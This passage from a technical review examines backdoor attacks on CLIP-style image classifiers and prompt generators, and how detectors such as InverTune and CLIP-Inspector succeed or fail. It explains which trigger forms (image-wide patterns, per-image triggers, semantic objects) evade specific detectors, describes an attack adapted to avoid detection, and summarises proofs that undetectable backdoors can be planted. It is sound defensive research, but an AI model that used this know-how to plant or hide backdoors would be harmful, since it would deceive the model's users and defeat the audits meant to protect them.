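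Neural Antidote doesn't need to identify the target class, so it can't fail by repairing the wrong one. But the agency wouldn't learn whether the provider had planted a backdoor, and would have no grounds for rejecting the model or refusing to use that provider again.

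## When the attack does not match the detector's assumptions

Every trigger search depends on an assumption about the trigger. To test the effect of a wrong assumption, Wang, Cai and colleagues ran the same defence, InverTune, on two versions of a CLIP model with a poisoned image encoder. The versions had the same target class and differed only in the form of the trigger. InverTune identified the correct class in only one of them.

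### How InverTune picks a target

CLIP accepts any text as a class, so a search through all possible targets has no natural end. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InverTune*, avoid the class-by-class search. They create a single image change that makes the model misclassify as many pictures as possible, without aiming at any class. Then they compare how often the model predicts each class with and without the change, and pick the class with the largest increase:

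$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y}\big[P_{\text{changed}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\big]$$

InverTune assumes that a backdoor makes one kind of error unusually easy to cause. A search for any wrong answer should therefore tend to find that error, so the wrong answers should be concentrated in the target class. InverTune then reconstructs a trigger for that class and fine-tunes the neurons that respond most strongly to it.

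Sun and colleagues tried this on six poisoned encoders, all with "mushroom" as the target, and counted the predictions for 50,000 ImageNet pictures.

| Attack | Trigger | Increase for "mushroom" (points) | Largest increase for another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang's BadCLIP | patch | 97.23 | 2.13 (agaric) |
| Blended | noise over the whole image | 61.06 | 4.76 (doormat) |
| BadNet | patch | 39.93 | 23.28 (echidna) |
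| SIG | stripes over the whole image | 37.40 | 17.59 (agaric) |
| WaNet | warp | 26.38 | 25.99 (agaric) |
| BadEncoder | patch | 4.20 | 0.58 (pillow) |

InverTune picked the right class all six times, though for WaNet the margin over "agaric", another kind of mushroom, was only 192 pictures.

### The same target with a different trigger

Wang, Cai and colleagues used Liang's attack with "banana" as the target. When the trigger was the original small patch, InverTune's image change made the model classify 76.34% of pictures as bananas. They then replaced the patch with an optimised pattern spread over the whole image. The new backdoor worked on 93.77% of triggered images, but InverTune identified "screen" as the target, which received 72.95% of predictions, while "banana" received hardly any.

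Sun and colleagues describe InverTune's image change as a universal perturbation made with an existing attack, AdvCLIP. Wang, Cai and colleagues describe it as a local patch, and a patch would explain the result. A search for a harmful patch can exploit a backdoor that responds to patches. If the backdoor responds only to a faint pattern across the image, the search cannot exploit it and finds a patch that pushes images into whichever class is naturally easiest to reach with a patch. That class may have been "screen" because a bright square in a photograph can look like one.

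When InverTune used the wrong target class, the backdoor still worked on 72.62% of triggered images after the repair. When Wang, Cai and colleagues gave it the true target and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 3.45%, with the same clean accuracy. They propose a rival repair method, and in their runs of InverTune on Liang's original attack, the backdoor worked more often after repair than Sun and colleagues report (4.70% against 0.17% on the same type of encoder). Neither fact can explain the difference between 72.62% and 3.45%, because both repairs used the same model and settings.

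An auditor would have had no warning of the mistake, because the formula always returns a class and 72.95% looks almost as convincing as 76.34%. Sun and colleagues expect errors to spread fairly evenly across the classes when a model has no backdoor, but here they were concentrated in a class that no attacker had chosen. A cutoff wouldn't help either, since the correct answer for BadEncoder came from an increase of only 4.20 points.

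### Some spread-out triggers are easier to find

InverTune worked against Blended, SIG and WaNet, which also affect the whole image, so a spread-out trigger isn't enough to make it fail. Blended and SIG use strong patterns, and a patch may contain enough noise or striping to partly activate their backdoors, just as a small mask from Neural Cleanse was enough to activate Blended in a prompt-tuned model. A patch may not even partly activate a backdoor whose trigger was optimised against the encoder.

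InverTune also failed against BadVision, another attack that optimises a faint pattern over the whole image. It identified the target as "maraca" instead of "mushroom", and the attack still succeeded 55.70% of the time after the repair. BadVision also trains the encoder to distinguish its trigger from other adversarial noise, so the form of the trigger may not be the only reason InverTune failed.

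Wang, Cai and colleagues compared the two kinds of search. For each of 256 pictures, they looked for the faint image-wide change and the 32 × 32 patch that moved the image vector furthest, again without aiming at a class. The table shows how much more each raised the target's probability than a random change of the same kind did, and where the target ranked among 1,000 classes by increase in probability.

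| Poisoned encoder | Trigger | Image-wide change | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVision | faint, whole image | +30.61 points, rank 1 | +0.03 points, rank 218 |
| Liang's BadCLIP | 16 × 16 patch | +0.11 points, rank 147 | +3.43 points, rank 1 |

The second row matters for CLIP-Inspector, which searches only for faint image-wide changes. None of the four attacks in the fifty-model test used a small, bright patch, the oldest kind of trigger. If a prompt-tuned model behaved like Liang's encoder, CLIP-Inspector might miss a patch backdoor. The comparison is loose, because CLIP-Inspector targets each class in turn and looks for one pattern that works on every image. It also detected the three poisoned encoders it was tried on, including one with a triangle trigger. Running CLIP-Inspector on a few CoCoOp models trained with patch triggers would show whether it misses them.

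One remedy is to search for both harmful patches and harmful image-wide changes. GARD, a repair method from Wang, Cai and colleagues, does this and trains the encoder to ignore both, without needing to identify a target. It reduced the success rate of all six attacks they tested to below 1% on two types of encoder. Without the patch search, Liang's attack still succeeded 99.84% of the time, and without the image-wide search, BadVision succeeded 36.63% of the time.

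GARD needs far more data than a small client is likely to have. With 20,000 labelled pictures it reduced BadVision's success rate to 0.63%, but with 1,000 the rate was still 87.59%. GARD also changes the encoder, so it would need modification to work on a backdoor in a prompt generator. A detector could use the idea by running a patch search alongside the image-wide one. That would increase the computing time, and a clean model could cause a false alarm in either search.

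### An attack designed with CLIP-Inspector in mind

An attacker who knows how the detector searches can also make the backdoor harder to find without changing the trigger's form. Jindal and colleagues tested this with a version of BadCLIP that responds to little except its exact trigger. CLIP-Inspector usually recovers an approximation of the trigger, so a backdoor that approximations do not activate should be difficult to detect.

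The change reduced the attack's average success rate from 99.04% to 64.07% on seen classes and from 96.70% to 48.02% on unseen classes.

| Dataset | ASR, attacker's trigger (seen classes) | Images sent to the target by the recovered pattern | Score | Score of 2 or more, and at least 50% of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 64.11% | 67.29% | 11.20 | yes |
| Textures | 63.04% | 31.54% | 6.86 | no |
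| Satellite images | 52.38% | 67.77% | 1.66 | no |
| Aircraft | 93.04% | 58.50% | 6.32 | yes |
| Food | 56.35% | 95.02% | 13.32 | yes |
| ImageNet | 71.68% | 98.83% | 11.67 | yes |
| Flowers | 69.33% | 94.04% | 11.91 | yes |
| Pets | 37.26% | 56.54% | 10.62 | yes |
| Scenes | 67.73% | 97.17% | 12.04 | yes |
| Human actions | 65.80% | 30.96% | 8.97 | no |

Nine of the ten models pass the score threshold, but only seven also meet the 50% condition. Jindal and colleagues count eight. The scores appear to be the combined scores from before the final standardisation. With seven of ten detected, the exact 95% interval for the true detection rate is 35% to 93%, so the test can't show whether the change made detection harder than for ordinary BadCLIP, where CLIP-Inspector found nine of ten.

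In seven of the ten models, the recovered pattern sent a larger share of unrelated pictures to the target than the attacker's own trigger did on seen classes. Evidently, the backdoor still responded to a range of patterns, and the training had mainly weakened its response to the attacker's trigger.

CLIP-Inspector missed the satellite model for a different reason. The recovered pattern worked on 67.77% of images, more than in three of the models that CLIP-Inspector detected, but the score was too low. Having only ten classes may explain this, as it may for the ordinary BadCLIP satellite model.

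### Does evasion always cost the attacker?

Jindal and colleagues conclude that any adaptation making detection less likely "would inevitably harm the attacker's objective". They tested one adaptation, at one strength, with one model per dataset, and those tests can't support a claim about every adaptation.

The drop in the attacker's success rate also varied a great deal. On seen aircraft classes, it fell only from 99.94% to 93.04%, while the recovered pattern's rate fell from 94.3% to 58.5%, not far above the 50% cutoff. On unseen aircraft classes, the attacker's success rate fell much further, from 91.72% to 35.03%, but this wouldn't matter if the client only needed the classes used in training.

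Some attackers could also accept a less reliable trigger. The human-actions backdoor escaped detection and still worked on 65.80% of triggered images. If the outcomes for different images were independent, an attacker with three attempts would succeed at least once about 96% of the time.

Tests of other detectors give some support to the weaker claim that evading detection tends to make a backdoor less effective. The backdoors that evaded DECREE worked only 69.9% of the time. The attacks designed to evade AMDET and GARD kept success rates of about 97% or more, but AMDET still detected nearly all of them and GARD still removed them. However, in each case the same researchers designed both the defence and the attack, and they had little reason to keep trying until the defence failed.

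### Ordinary objects as triggers

A semantic trigger is something that already belongs in the picture, such as water or a tree, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the image file. Jindal and colleagues list such triggers as untested and say that nobody had yet demonstrated them on CLIP.

That statement was out of date when their paper appeared in 2026. Hu, Liao and colleagues had already used ordinary concepts as triggers on CLIP in *C² Attack* (2025). They score every training picture for how strongly it shows a chosen concept, then give the top 1% the target label without changing the pictures. After training, a duck on water might be classified as a boat. They report high success rates and say that existing defences struggle to detect the attack.

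Their attack fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder together with a new classifier, so comparing the encoder with OpenAI's release would reveal the change. The attack doesn't show that a semantic backdoor would work with frozen encoders. There is reason to expect one could, because CLIP's image vectors already carry information about things like water, and the meta-network takes those vectors as input.

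CLIP-Inspector might still find such a backdoor if a faint pattern could make most pictures look like water to the encoder. The universal patterns Huang and colleagues found suggest this is possible in principle, though those patterns were stronger than CLIP-Inspector allows.

A simpler check might work better. The auditor could look at which unrelated pictures the model assigns to each class and check whether they share something unrelated to that class. The auditor's pool will probably contain some pictures with water, and a backdoored model would assign those to the target class without any added pattern.

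The buyer could also discover the backdoor with their own test, but only if the trigger is common. If the backdoor affected only the 1% of pictures that show the concept most strongly, it would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point.

### A different trigger for each image

Some attacks on ordinary classifiers compute a new trigger for every image. Jindal and colleagues cite two such attacks but test neither. These attacks conflict with CLIP-Inspector's central assumption that one pattern works on all images.

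A simplified calculation shows how badly the search could fail. Suppose each of $N$ pictures responds only to its own pattern of brighter and darker values, and the patterns are unrelated. The best shared pattern follows the majority at every colour value. On average, it achieves only this fraction of the effect that each picture's own pattern would have:

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

For 1,000 pictures, that is about 2.5%, and on held-out pictures the expected effect is zero.

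Real triggers would probably have more in common than this. The meta-network has to respond to all of them, so they must produce some shared signal in the image vectors, and a fixed pattern might imitate that signal. Results on WaNet partly support this, since its pixel changes also differ between pictures and CLIP-Inspector found most of its targets. But WaNet applies the same warp each time, and an attack that computes a new trigger for each picture could vary much more.

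### Other kinds of prompt and other encoders

All fifty models in the main test used CoCoOp. Backdoors in fixed prompts have since become a separate research topic in medicine. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies them in four CLIP-style models for chest X-rays and tissue images. The attack trains a prompt together with faint noise and also places a patch on the image. Its designers had earlier reported success rates above 90%.

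Khan, Nawaz and colleagues then moved the backdoored prompt and its trigger, unchanged, to other medical models. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the dataset and on which model it came from. A hospital that downloads a prompt from a public repository should therefore have it checked with the model that will use it, since a scan on another model might give a different result. The researchers also propose a repair that trains a new prompt to classify clean images correctly while moving it away from the suspect one. The repair doesn't determine whether the original prompt had a backdoor.

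CLIP-Inspector could scan a fixed-prompt model without modification, because it needs only the complete classifier. The choice of candidate classes might cause trouble, though. Bai and colleagues' fixed-prompt version of BadCLIP almost never worked on unseen classes. Jindal and colleagues' candidate lists include classes that the provider didn't train on, and a fixed-prompt model could assign triggered pictures to these classes instead of the target. An auditor would do better to scan the client's own classes first and add others only in a second scan.

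MaPLe and similar multi-modal methods add learned vectors to the image encoder as well as the text encoder. The original encoder weights can match OpenAI's release exactly while the added vectors change how the encoder responds to an image, so a weight match is weaker evidence that the image encoder is clean. An encoder test such as DECREE might detect a backdoor in these vectors, but only if the auditor runs it with them in place. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes backdoors planted through this kind of tuning, but in models that locate objects in a picture rather than in classifiers. No published work appears to test CLIP-Inspector on MaPLe classifiers.

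Jindal and colleagues also used only one size of encoder, ViT-B/16, for their prompt-tuned models. Defence results don't always carry over from one encoder to another. After Sun and colleagues used PAR, a repair method based on fine-tuning, against Liang's attack, the attack's success rate was 1.17% on RN101, 18.14% on ViT-B/16 and 76.37% on ViT-B/32. CLIP-Inspector works differently and may vary less between encoders, but its threshold and its 32 steps would need checking on each new one.

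### Access through an interface only

CLIP-Inspector needs the model's weights, so a client can't run it if the provider keeps the model on its own servers and only lets the client send images and receive predictions.

If the interface returns exact similarities, an auditor could estimate how each pixel affects the output by changing one colour value at a time. That would take 150,528 extra queries for each picture at each step. With 32 pictures per batch, 32 steps and 50 classes, the total would be about 7.7 billion. Methods that change many values at once need fewer queries, but their estimates are noisier, and nobody appears to have tried them on a prompt-tuned CLIP model. If the interface returns only the name of the winning class, the search is even harder because most small changes do not alter the output.

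Defences that work through an interface tend to examine individual images. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) proposes one that needs only the image vectors. It covers one region of an image at a time and measures how far the vector moves, then uses the surrounding content to fill in regions with an unusually large effect. The paper reports attack success rates as low as 1.05% on two ten-class datasets.

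This approach is better suited to a sticker or patch than to BadCLIP's trigger, which covers the whole image, so there is no single region to remove. BadCLIP also barely moves the image vector, the quantity the method measures. The method cleans pictures one by one, so the client would still not know whether the provider had planted a backdoor.

### What theory says about detection

These gaps may be failures of particular methods or limits on all of them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two theoretical results on this question, both for a dishonest training provider.

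Their first construction works with any classifier and uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The provider adds a check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker hides the signature in slight changes to the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only send queries can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with access to both.

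This result fits the interface-only setting well, because the client can't see the program running on the provider's servers. It doesn't carry over easily to a delivered CoCoOp model, because the guarantee doesn't cover an auditor who can read the weights. The provider would also have to build the signature check from a two-layer meta-network with 32 hidden units, followed by a text encoder it can't change. That seems very unlikely to be possible, although the paper doesn't address the question.

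The second construction does hide the backdoor from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The provider draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution, and if certain mathematical problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can distinguish them from numbers drawn from the usual one. The proof doesn't apply to CoCoOp, which trains both layers of its meta-network. Guarantees of this kind also describe what happens as networks grow large, so little can be concluded from them about a network as small as CoCoOp's. The theorem therefore leaves open whether anyone can plant an undetectable backdoor in a CoCoOp prompt generator.

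In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treat detection as a statistical test of whether a model came from clean or backdoored training. They prove that no detector can work for every attack without some knowledge of the attacker's strategy, unless the number of possible inputs is very small.

Telling a backdoor from correct behavior requires some knowledge of either the task or the kind of attack. Suppose a model classifies deer photographs with a faint pattern as wolves. The model has a backdoor if the pattern means nothing, but it is correct if the pattern is a genuine marker of wolf photographs.

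The condition on the number of inputs holds for photographs, because the number of possible images is enormous even at a tiny size. The condition that the detector has no information about the attack doesn't hold for CLIP-Inspector, which assumes that a faint pattern can send unrelated pictures to one class. The auditor also knows that honest training should leave the encoders unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with CLIP-Inspector's results on the fifty models. Pichler and colleagues also say that detection can succeed in specific settings.

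The theorem also does not settle whether one detector could cover every backdoor that fits into a CoCoOp prompt generator. Because the encoders are frozen and only 34,816 parameters are trainable, a provider can produce far fewer kinds of behaviour than the general result allows for. A proof for this narrower case would have to account for those restrictions, and neither paper attempts one.
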